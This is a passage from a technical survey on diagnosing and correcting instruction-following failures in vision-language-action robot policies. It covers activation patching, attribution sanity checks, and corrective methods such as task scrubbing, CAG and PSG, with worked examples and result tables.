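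The same researchers also compare the influence of language and viewpoint on a single scale, the language share. They draw a line between the two training reference points and measure how far h moves along it when only the instruction changes from B to A (S_L) and when only the viewpoint does (S_V):

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

Suppose h is at 10 on this line for task A with viewpoint A, 8 for task B with viewpoint A, 2 for task A with viewpoint B, and 0 for task B with viewpoint B. Changing the instruction moves h by 2 with either viewpoint (10 − 8 and 2 − 0), so S_L is 2. Changing the viewpoint moves h by 8 with either instruction (10 − 2 and 8 − 0), so S_V is 8 and the language share is 0.2.

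If there are equal numbers of images from both viewpoints, S_L and S_V are the Shapley values of language and viewpoint. The replacement inputs are the other task's instruction and image, which avoids the problem of blank inputs. But the bowls remained where they had been in training, so neither a high language share nor a low action margin rules out an instruction shortcut.

### Borrowing activations from another run

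Grant and colleagues extended patching from single steps to whole runs. At every time step t of run B, they replaced the activations H in chosen layers ℓ with those that they had recorded in run A:

H_t^(B,ℓ) ← H_t^(A,ℓ)

In one experiment, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and inserted backbone activations from a run with the correct one. Success rose from 6% to 80% in the Goal suite, from 22% to 70% in Object and from 62% to 78% in Spatial, although the increase in Spatial was not statistically significant. They call the backbone the visual pathway and take the recovery as evidence that vision dominates the action. But the backbone had also processed the correct instruction during the recorded run, and the recovery in the Goal suite means that the inserted activations must have carried information from that instruction. The experiment shows that the backbone's activations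 are nearly enough to restore the behaviour, but it does not separate the effects of vision and language.

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues inserted activations from a different task into two of the last layers of π0.5's action expert. Excluding near-ties, the resulting actions were closer to those of the inserted task than to those of the current one 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the inserted task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why it fails when objects move.

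The inserted activations encode movements to fixed positions, but this is weak evidence about how the policy normally works. Replacing every action token near the end of the network, at every step, leaves the current image little influence on the movement, so even a perfectly grounded policy would probably repeat the recorded path. Without the inserted activations, the real arm went to the displaced object.

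Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, intervened earlier, at the point where the action expert reads the backbone. π0.5 stores the keys and values of its image and instruction tokens in a cache. At every step, the researchers replaced this cache with one from another task whose object was also in the scene. The arm ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 control runs. A similar swap in GR00T N1.7 had this effect in 121 of 200 runs. Neither policy completed the other task in any run.

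The cache contained the other task's first image as well as its instruction, so the change of direction could have come from either. It also replaced the current view with a fixed one, which may be why the arm never finished. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems in a smaller test. They kept the image the same and, for a single prediction, replaced only the final layer's cache with one computed with another instruction. The resulting change in movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstrated path for that instruction and 0.18 with the paths for other tasks. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, so the instruction's effect on the cache partly steered the arm.

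They also examined 45 runs in which π0.5 responded to an altered instruction by performing a different task from its training. For each run, they computed the cache that each of the ten training instructions would have produced with the same image, and ranked these caches by similarity to the actual one. The task that the arm performed ranked first in 34 runs. When they compared only the words of the instructions, it ranked first in 22. In these runs, the policy seems to have processed an unfamiliar request much like a familiar one before it generated any movement. This failure differs from the one in which π0.5 locates the object and then goes to the object's old place.

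### Information that does not control the action

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked for a gap between what a policy represents and what it does. They placed π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also learn to predict images in familiar Object-suite scenes, but requested a different object. The policies went towards the scene's original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs, and towards the requested object in at most 13.0%.

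They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues had similarly found that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy even where the instruction barely affected behaviour, so a network can contain information that doesn't control its actions.

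However, a probe can succeed on the instruction tokens without finding any information about where the object is. These tokens represent a sentence that names the object, so the probe only has to distinguish "milk" from "butter". Zhang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of a gap between seeing and acting, because they found information about the object's location and then showed, by blocking routes, that it affected the arm but that the shortcut often overrode it.

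Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes directly to the action expert. For each action token i and source token j, they added up the attention-weighted value vectors over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), giving a vector e_ij, and calculated

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖

Adding s_ij over all the instruction tokens gives the instruction's share. In π0.5 this was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 2% on the two-armed simulation benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 and 10% on a real robot. The researchers describe this contribution as weak, but the share covers only the direct pathway, because any information from the instruction that has passed into the image tokens counts as vision. A larger share is not necessarily better. In Zhang and colleagues' test, π0.5 reached moved objects more often when the direct contribution was zero.

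In one example from Jiang and colleagues, π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after they changed the request to BBQ sauce. This may not be typical, because BBQ sauce was also an exception for Zhang and colleagues. In all ten images they checked, another object's name drew more attention to the BBQ sauce than its own name did. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name always drew the most. A single policy can apparently locate some objects by name but not others, even though its arm often makes the same mistake with both.

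Fine-tuning may contribute to such failures. Jiang and colleagues split the instruction tokens' activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the requested object could:

U_scene = R²_both − R²_object

U_object = R²_both − R²_scene

Here R² is the share of the variation that a statistical model explains using the scene, the object or both. In every layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onwards, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the object after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the policy learning to rely on familiar scenes, but they state they have not established a causal mechanism. To test for one, they could patch the original components back into the fine-tuned policy and see whether the arm goes to the requested object.

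## Checking whether an attribution score is right

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained policy, so researchers cannot check a score against it directly. They can instead test whether the score behaves as a correct one should. The score should usually change when the network's weights change, and altering an input with a high score should affect the action more than altering an input with a low score.

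### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution scores depend on what a network has learned. A saliency map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. They computed maps for trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed the maps again. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

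Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to score coarse regions of the image, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, as an edge detector does without any training.

The result for Grad⊙Input depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. When they randomised the top layers of a large classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero almost at once. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Much of the pattern came from the input itself, since a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the gradient.

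This is a problem for the modality shares of Jain and colleagues, because the L2 norm also discards signs. Suppose the gradients g_i are random, with a mean of zero and the same spread σ for every feature. The expected square of a modality's score is then

E[A_m²] = Σ x_i² · E[g_i²] = σ² · Σ x_i²

so the score depends only on the size of the feature vector. If the vectors for vision, language and the previous action have norms of 30, 10 and 10, their shares will be roughly 60%, 20% and 20% in a network that has learned nothing. Shares for a trained policy mean little until someone compares them with figures like these.

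Jain and colleagues' comparison of policies before and after training is a rough version of the weight test. The shares changed clearly for three of the four policies, so the shares must depend partly on the learned weights, but they could still be incorrect. Researchers could run a version of the label test by shuffling the instructions among the demonstrations and retraining. The instructions would no longer predict the movements, so a useful language score should drop.

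*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the images. It combined two objects in one picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each. This design is useful because the object that should be highlighted is known in advance. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the modified test.

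Researchers can also check attribution scores on robot policies. Xie and Alanwar's single OpenVLA-OFT policy followed new instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite but not in its Object suite, so a correct language score should be much higher in the Goal suite.

### From a map to a claim about behaviour

A score can describe a network accurately and still mislead its reader. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied this problem in agents that learn video games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In 11 papers, they found 46 cases where saliency maps were used to support a claim about an agent. Only 3 of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

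They then tested three claims of this kind on two Atari games. They changed the state of the game instead of blurring or masking pixels, so every altered image was one the game could render.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim for such gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting got weaker in one direction and stronger in the other.
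- In the maze game Amidar, maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own figure. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as resetting it at intervals. The agent's rewards changed, but the saliency of the display followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.041 to 0.274.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the agent. Measurements showed almost no relation between distance and saliency, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

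These results are stronger evidence against the claims than against the maps. Altering the display changed how well the agent played, so the maps correctly marked it as important, although they did not show how the agent used it. If the highlighting depends on where the gap is, the map may accurately describe an agent that never learned to recognise gaps.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are suitable for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. They recommend making each claim falsifiable by naming the salient object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. One testable claim would be that the policy matches colour words to mugs, so the arm will go to the red mug wherever it stands. A language share of 40% does not support such a claim by itself.

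### Gradients against real replacements

Researchers can also compare a gradient score with the effect it is supposed to estimate. Attribution patching is a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, and Wulff and Cangelosi tested how well it works in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 steps from demonstrations in LIBERO's Long suite and altered the instructions in five ways:

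- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

Let M be the error of the predicted movement, measured against the demonstration. For activation patching at layer ℓ, the researchers ran the policy with the altered instruction but inserted the activations a_clean from the run with the original one:

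effect = M(altered run with a_clean at layer ℓ) − M(altered run)

Attribution patching estimates this from the slope of M in the altered run:

estimate = (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂M/∂a

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the layers together, whereas activation patching needs another forward pass for each layer. Grad⊙Input is the same kind of estimate, except that it uses zero instead of the second run's activations and reverses the sign, so evidence about attribution patching is also relevant to Grad⊙Input.

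The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the effects. Pearson's correlation measures how close they are to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only their rankings.

| Policy | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient predicted the measured effects very well for GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all for π0.5. Leaving out the reversed directions improved only the ranking for π0.5, and that improvement could be due to chance. At four layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of a reversed direction was between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effect had the opposite sign and a magnitude of at least 0.05.

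The function s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) shows how a gradient can miss a large change in output. It rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Its slope is s(x) · (1 − s(x)), and a first-order estimate multiplies the slope at the starting point by the distance moved, so an estimate that starts at a flat end can be far too small.

| Start | End | Actual change | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
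| 0 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

The estimate is good for a small step but three times too large for a long step from the middle of the curve. From the flat part, it misses 97% of the change. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attention weight follows this curve when only one token's key changes. If a token already gives nearly all its attention to the word "left", the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the word could redirect the attention completely.

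Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which two large effects nearly cancel out. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01. They reduce both kinds of failure by recomputing the attention weights exactly and by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Wulff and Cangelosi used the method without these corrections. They suspect a threshold or saturation effect in π0.5 but did not test for one.

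The five kinds of alteration also had different effects on the policies. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T N1.7 it had about the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the action depended only weakly on which object the instruction named. Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects, especially in early layers. However, this was possible only for instructions that contained a direction, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap.

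M also measures the distance from the original demonstration, so it rises both when the policy correctly obeys the reversed instruction and when the new wording merely confuses it. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that language influences the action. The signs of the values also need careful interpretation. By their formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activations reduced the error, as expected, but they interpret negative values in late layers as cases where the altered instruction may have helped.

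### Attention to the instruction

Attention weights are easy to read off, and a policy that attends mostly to its instruction might seem unlikely to follow a visual cue. Gerigk and colleagues tested this idea by training policies to look at the image less. They added the average attention from action tokens to image tokens, A, to the usual training loss:

L = L_action + λ · mean(A), with λ = 1

The policies again learned two tasks, each recorded from its own camera viewpoint. The language share compares how far the instruction and the viewpoint move the action representation. The penalty raised this share above 90% in every model. The table gives results in percent for the crossed combinations of task and viewpoint.

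| Model | Shortcut rate, no penalty | Shortcut rate, penalty | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 10 ± 1 | 67 ± 4 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 ± 26 | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 6 | 56 ± 5 |
| π0 | 99 ± 1 | 68 ± 31 | 0 ± 0 | 3 ± 2 |
| π0.5 | 100 ± 0 | 79 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |

The penalty worked well for the two SmolVLA models. In most runs, though, π0 and π0.5 still went for the bowl location that matched the viewpoint, and they almost never completed the instructed task. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of information flow. In π0, for example, image and instruction tokens can attend to each other, so the instruction tokens can pick up information about the viewpoint and pass it to the action tokens, even if the action tokens don't attend directly to the image.

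That explains why the attention weights were misleading, but not why the language share was misleading too. The share covers the viewpoint's whole effect, so it should include a cue that travels through the instruction tokens. If the action representations lie on the line between the two training reference points, a language share of s implies an average action margin of 1 − 2s. A share of 0.9 gives a margin of −0.8, which should mean the policy follows its instruction.

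The mismatch may arise because Gerigk and colleagues compute the share from the first image of each run, and the viewpoint could gain influence later, before the gripper closes. Another possible reason is that the representations lie well off the line. In either case, a measure that works for ordinary policies may stop working once training targets something closely related to it.

### Masking the important regions

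For images, the natural check is to hide the high-scoring regions and see whether the action changes. In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined gradient maps with masking in OpenVLA, π0 and their own QwenVLA-OFT, using 1,500 real robot demonstrations from BridgeData V2. They first applied Grad-CAM at each layer. In early layers, the highest scores were on the robot arm and the object it was handling, but in deeper layers they spread to less relevant parts of the image.

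The researchers then zeroed the image tokens for the arm, the object and the area between them, one layer at a time, and measured the error of the predicted action. Zeroing tokens in early layers raised the error substantially, while zeroing all of them in the deepest layers made little difference. Both methods thus seem to show that the policy uses visual information less in deeper layers.

The masked regions came from a separate object detector, not from the gradient map, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The experiment shows that the arm and the object matter in early layers, but not that tokens with high gradient scores matter more than others. Showing this would require masking the highest-scoring tokens and comparing the result with masking an equal number of random ones. Kim and Park's deletion tests apply the same logic to whole modalities.

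Luo and colleagues also infer that deep layers make too little use of visual information. But the action tokens may already contain the relevant image information by then, in which case masking the image tokens changes nothing. When they fed features from a second vision network into the deep layers, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 65.5% to 88%, compared with 73% when they added such features at the start. This suggests that deep layers can benefit from more visual detail, which is compatible with either explanation.

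Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use masking to compute the score itself. They blur random parts of the image, measure the squared change in the predicted action, and score each region by the average change over the trials that blurred it. They also calculate a "nuisance mass ratio", the fraction of the most important tokens that belong to the background or to irrelevant objects. They report that this ratio predicts how well a policy generalises and that their score is more faithful than existing methods. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies the same score and a gradient method to navigation agents. It computes the score from changes in both position and direction.

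The score measures real changes in the output, so it avoids the problem of saturated gradients. But a policy can have a low nuisance ratio and still rely on a shortcut. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rightly count the robot's own arm as relevant, because a policy needs the gripper's position. A policy that relied only on the view of its arm while repeating a memorised path to the object's old position would therefore have a ratio of zero, the ideal value.

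### Accurate scores and cheap ones

Even if an attribution score passed all of these tests, a high language share would not be evidence of grounding. Activation patching would confirm that the word "red" controls the action both in a robot that looks for the red mug and in one that has learned "red means left".

Defenders of gradient methods can reply that gradients take little compute and need only narrow down where to intervene. Kramár and colleagues argue this for language models, where a single 1,024-token prompt can involve 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch individually. They rank the candidates with attribution patching, then check the top ones with activation patching. In their experiments, attribution patching beat all the other methods they tried for deciding what to check first. They also patch random subsets of the remaining candidates to estimate how much the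 gradient may have missed.

A gradient saves little computation when the candidates are whole modalities, because a policy has only three or four of them and replacing each in turn adds only three or four predictions per step. It saves much more when the candidates are thousands of image tokens or time steps, or when each test requires a full run. However, Kim and Park's results suggest that a gradient may select the wrong steps for a whole run even if it estimates the next action well.

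Researchers therefore have to check for each policy whether gradients are good enough for choosing cases, by comparing them with real replacements on a small sample. GR00T N1.7 would pass this check for altered instructions, but π0.5 would fail. The sample should include low-scoring cases, because checking only high-scoring ones can reveal false alarms but not missed effects. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring steps contain no large effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such steps do. They can then use the gradient to find the steps where the word "red" matters most, and move the mug before those steps to see where the arm goes.

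## Using the diagnosis to correct the agent

Researchers can test a diagnosis by trying the repair it suggests. Suppose a robot reaches for the wrong mug because, during training, it could infer the task from the scene alone. Breaking the link between scene and task should make the robot reach for the right mug when the scene and the instruction disagree, and should change little when they agree. The same repair should do little for a robot that fails for some other reason. Extra data or a modified loss can improve almost any policy, so an improvement alone is weak evidence of what was wrong.

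### Adding instructions that the scene leaves open

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, changed the data. Like Lian and colleagues, they reasoned that a policy has no need to read the instruction if the image already determines the action. Recordings of robots driving around buildings are an extreme case, because each image comes with one route and often no instruction at all. The researchers gave such images several instructions, each with its own movement:

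1. They cut each recorded route where the robot turned, and labelled each piece with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At each cut, they showed the image to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, and asked what else the robot could have done there. Where the robot turned right towards a hallway, the answer might be to turn left towards a door. The model also had to name the matching simple command.
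3. A small policy, trained to follow only the simple commands, generated the next eight steps of movement.
4. They added the image, the new instruction and the new movement to the training data.

Let C be the simple command. Since C is computed from the movement, it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the movement does, so

I(A; L | V) ≥ H(C | V) − H(C | L, V)

If four commands are equally common for one image and the instruction always determines the command, the right-hand side is 2 bits. It is zero if each image has only one instruction. But an instruction such as "turn right at the orange table" satisfies the condition through the word "right" alone, so a policy could follow it without finding the table.

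Glossop and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of grounding when the instruction names only an object and the possible targets are on opposite sides of the robot. They tested 27 instructions in three real environments, with five runs each. The table shows successes out of 45. The standard VLA learned only from instructions that described what the robot had actually done, and the small network has no pretrained vision-language model.

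| Kind of instruction | Standard VLA | VLA with added instructions | Small network with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 | 24 | 18 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Move relative to something | 14 | 17 | 18 |

Overall, the added instructions raised the VLA's success from 17% to 50%, a gain of 33 points rather than the 27 stated in the paper's text. The small network also beat the standard VLA on all three kinds of instruction, which supports the diagnosis that the data is at fault. But the new method also supplied 86,000 extra pieces of movement. Training on the same pieces with shuffled instructions would show how much of the gain came from matching words to movements.

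The standard VLA did better than the improved one on two instructions, to go to the left of a pillar and to go to the right of it. It succeeded in all five runs of each, while the improved VLA succeeded in only one. If both tests began from the same place, a policy that ignored its instructions could not have done this, so describing the standard VLA as largely ignoring language is too strong. The new labels also contained errors. Human judges found about 70% of the added instructions fully correct, and most errors were in how the movement related to the scene, which matters most for grounding.

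In tests on a robot arm, the improved VLA's advantage over the standard one was larger when the scene didn't reveal the task, as the diagnosis implies. With only the relevant objects on the table, the standard VLA succeeded in 32 of 60 runs and the improved one in 35. With other objects present, the standard VLA succeeded in 19 and the improved one in 32. The paper gives 35 for this last figure, but its six per-task results add up to 32, which makes the gain over the standard VLA 22 percentage points instead of 27. In the cluttered scenes, the standard VLA put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 runs but never in a pot or on a cloth. The improved VLA succeeded in 8 runs with the pot and 2 with the cloth, but only 4 with the plate, apparently because it had partly lost a tendency that happened to produce the right action for the plate.

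### Discounting what one input already predicts

Other researchers keep the data and change the training objective. An early example comes from visual question answering, where models learned that most bananas are yellow and stopped checking the picture. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, added a second branch that receives only the question. During training, the branch produces a mask between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the main model's scores are multiplied by it:

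score = f(V, Q) ⊙ σ(g(Q))

Here Q is the question, f is the main model, g is the question-only branch, σ turns the branch's output into the mask, and ⊙ multiplies each answer's score by its mask value. Suppose the main model gives "yellow" and "green" a score of 2 each, and the mask is 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 for green. Without the mask, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer is right. With it, the loss is 0.18 if the banana is yellow and 1.78 if it is green. The main model therefore learns little from questions that the words alone can answer and a lot from exceptions. After training, the researchers remove the question-only branch.

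Accuracy rose from about 38% to 47% on a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing, but fell by about two points on the ordinary version, where the language prior still helps. A correct diagnosis should lead to this pattern.

For a robot with a scene shortcut, the branch has to receive the image instead of the words. In *LangForce*, Lian and colleagues train one network to make two predictions: a vision-only prior p(a | V) and a policy π(a | V, L) that also receives the instruction. They add a reward for the difference between them, which Bayes' rule turns into a statement about the instruction:

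log [π(a | V, L) / p(a | V)] = log [p(L | a, V) / p(L | V)]

The right-hand side is large if seeing the action as well as the image makes the instruction much easier to guess. If the demonstrated action already has probability 0.9 given the image, a perfect policy can gain only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If ten actions are equally likely, it can gain 3.3 bits.

In SimplerEnv, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The method needs no new demonstrations, but it cannot supply information that the data lack. Averaged over the training data, the log ratio for a perfect model is I(L; a | V), which is zero if every scene has only one task. The objective also cannot distinguish grounding from an instruction shortcut, because a robot that has learned "red means left" reveals its instruction through its movements just as clearly as one that looks for the red mug.

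### Making the image a less reliable guide to the task

Gerigk and colleagues act on the image features directly, with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier receives the average of the visual tokens and tries to predict which task the demonstration belongs to. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. Between the visual layers and the classifier, the researchers reverse the sign of the gradient. The classifier's weights therefore change to reduce L_task, while the weights θ of the visual layers change to increase it:

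θ ← θ − η (∂L_action/∂θ − w · ∂L_task/∂θ)

Here η is the size of the training step. As the classifier learns to recognise a task by its camera viewpoint, the visual features shift and make that cue less reliable. The instruction stays the same, so it becomes the more reliable cue.

The table gives results for the two LIBERO tasks recorded from very different viewpoints. Crossed runs pair the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. All numbers are percentages.

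| Model | Crossed success, without scrubbing | Crossed success, with scrubbing | Shortcut rate, with scrubbing | Success on training combinations, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 ± 3 | 0 | 62 and 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 | 64 ± 9 | 0 | 37 and 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 | 64 ± 10 | 0 | 34 and 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 ± 13 | 0 | 50 and 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 ± 17 | 0 | 70 and 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 ± 25 | 28 ± 46 | 66 and 45 |

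π0 passes the test well. Its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, almost half of its crossed runs succeeded, and its success on the training combinations hardly changed. For π0.5, scrubbing removed the shortcut in two of three training runs and failed in the other, and the average success on the training combinations dropped by 21 points.

A drop in shortcuts can't explain SmolVLA's improvement, because its shortcut rate was already zero. Scrubbing may have fixed a milder problem, in which the viewpoint disturbed the arm without sending it to the wrong bowl. SmolVLA also normally keeps its visual layers fixed, so Gerigk and colleagues had to add a trainable layer, which could have helped by itself. That explanation is less likely, because the attention penalty raised SmolVLA's crossed success almost as much as scrubbing did.

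The image features still contained information about the task after scrubbing. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but simple classifiers trained afterwards on the finished policy could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing makes the cue less convenient to learn from and increases the influence of language, which their language share also indicates. This fits the earlier evidence that a network can contain information that does not control its actions.

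The method also worked with a different cue in a second simulator, where the background colour had matched the side on which the robot should place a cube. π0's success in crossed runs rose from 0% to 62%, while its success on the training combinations fell by 9 points. Success on the training combinations fell further for SmolVLA-VLM, from 95% to 50%, and for π0.5, from 97% to 57%. π0.5 also still took the shortcut in 39% of crossed runs.

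When a real two-armed robot was trained to place a cup, the cup's colour matched the side it should go on. In a harder version, a towel in the background also matched that side. For each condition, the table gives percentages from 40 crossed runs of a single trained policy.

| Misleading cue and model | Success, without scrubbing | Success, with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Cup: SmolVLA | 77.5 | 95.0 |
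| Cup: SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Cup and towel: SmolVLA | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Cup and towel: SmolVLA-V1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

In the harder version, scrubbing removed the shortcut for both models, and success on the training combinations fell by only 2.5 points. The experiment did not include the π models, which had the most trouble in simulation.

Task scrubbing is harder to use outside such experiments. It needs a task label for every demonstration, and every test had only two tasks. The best w ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and setting, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by looking at crossed success. Building that test requires knowing which cue is misleading. The classifier also cannot distinguish irrelevant cues from relevant ones. If a bowl's position helps it predict the task, scrubbing will disturb that information too, which may explain some of the lost success.

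Giving language more influence is also the right remedy only for a scene shortcut. If the bowls are where they were in training, a scrubbed policy could still succeed through an instruction shortcut.

### Strengthening the whole instruction

Fang and colleagues correct the policy while it runs, without changing its weights. They attribute its failures to a vision-only preference that outweighs the instruction. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), predicts the movement twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

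a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, the policy is unchanged. Raising ω to 1.5, the recommended value for π0.5, increases the instruction's effect by 50%. If the arm would move 2 cm to the right without an instruction and 4 cm with one, it now moves 5 cm. In a second version of CAG, a separate model trained without language supplies a_without.

On LIBERO-CF, which requests new objects in familiar scenes, the version of CAG without training increased the share of runs in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. Success at the requested task rose only from 13.2% to 16.8%, while completion of the scene's original task fell from 60.9% to 43.5%. So CAG often stopped the arm from doing the original task without getting it to complete the requested one. With the version that uses the separate model, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of runs and completed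 the requested task in 21.7%. On a real robot, that version improved success by 17.2 percentage points on average.

CAG has little effect when an agent barely responds to the instruction. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT makes nearly the same movement whatever the instruction, so a_with − a_without is close to zero, even when multiplied by 1.5. Its rate of contact with the requested object was 2.0% without CAG and 1.6% with it.

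CAG can also worsen performance when the instruction itself sends the arm to the wrong place. After the alphabet soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 runs without CAG and in 5 of 50 with it. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the two pathways they had blocked in π0.5. One favours the object and the other favours its remembered position, and CAG amplifies their sum.

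### Treating the two pathways separately

Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which turns their diagnostic cuts into a correction. Let v be the shift that π0.5 predicts at each step of flow matching. The researchers compute v again with each pathway blocked:

v_g = v − v[image tokens cannot read the object names]

v_d = v − v[action tokens cannot read the instruction]

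v_PSG = v + a · v_g − b · v_d, with a = 5 and b = 1

Here v_g is the effect of the grounding pathway and v_d is the effect of the direct pathway. Since b is 1, PSG removes the direct effect completely and amplifies the grounding effect. It does not change the command that opens and closes the gripper.

A made-up example, which assumes that the effects add up, shows how PSG differs from CAG. Positive values point towards the soup. Suppose the soup has moved, and grounding contributes +2, the direct pathway −5, and the rest of the network nothing, so v is −3. CAG multiplies this by 1.5, giving −4.5, and the arm heads for the old place even faster. PSG gives −3 + 5 · 2 + 5 = +12, which points towards the soup. If the soup is where it was in training, both effects point towards it. With contributions of +2 and +5, v is +7 and PSG gives 7 + 10 − 5 = +12, so the arm still heads for the soup. The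 correction should therefore do little harm in familiar scenes.

The next table compares the methods on π0.5, in percent. The first two columns cover the Object suite with the requested object moved. The third gives average success on LIBERO's original tasks.

| Method | Reach rate, moved object | Success, moved object | Success, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 16.6 | 96.7 |
| CAG | 26.6 | 16.4 | 87.7 |
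| PSG | 52.6 | 40.8 | 95.2 |

These results fit the diagnosis well, as do tests of each half of the correction. In 200 further runs on the same ten tasks, the unmodified policy reached the object 42 times. Removing only the direct effect raised this to 75, amplifying only the grounding effect raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the grounding effect instead, the count fell to 23.

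The researchers chose a and b using 11 tasks that were also part of the evaluation, which accounts for some of PSG's advantage over CAG. In runs that shared neither a task nor a starting position with that selection, PSG reached the object 42.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for CAG and 18.2% for the unmodified policy. PSG takes about 0.25 seconds to plan a chunk of actions, compared with about 0.16 seconds normally.

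CAG does better than PSG in some tests with new requests. In the Spatial part of LIBERO-CF, CAG reached the requested object in 41.9% of runs, PSG in 38.8% and the unmodified policy in 30.3%. The difference was largest for the request to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin, a small dish, where CAG reached the right bowl in 92% of runs and PSG in 30%. The same request also appears in one of the suite's training tasks, so the location the policy recalls for it may have been correct, in which case CAG would gain from strengthening the shortcut. PSG also amplifies only object names, which cannot distinguish two identical bowls without the words "next to". In the Object part, where recalled locations are often wrong, PSG reached the requested object in 28.4% of runs and CAG in 13.6%.

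PSG can also interfere with later parts of a task. When objects in the Goal suite had moved, π0.5 always reached the bowl it had to put on the stove, with or without PSG. But it completed the task in 84% of runs without PSG and 40% with it. The direct pathway may carry useful information about where to put the bowl, which PSG would remove along with the shortcut.

### Where the corrections fail

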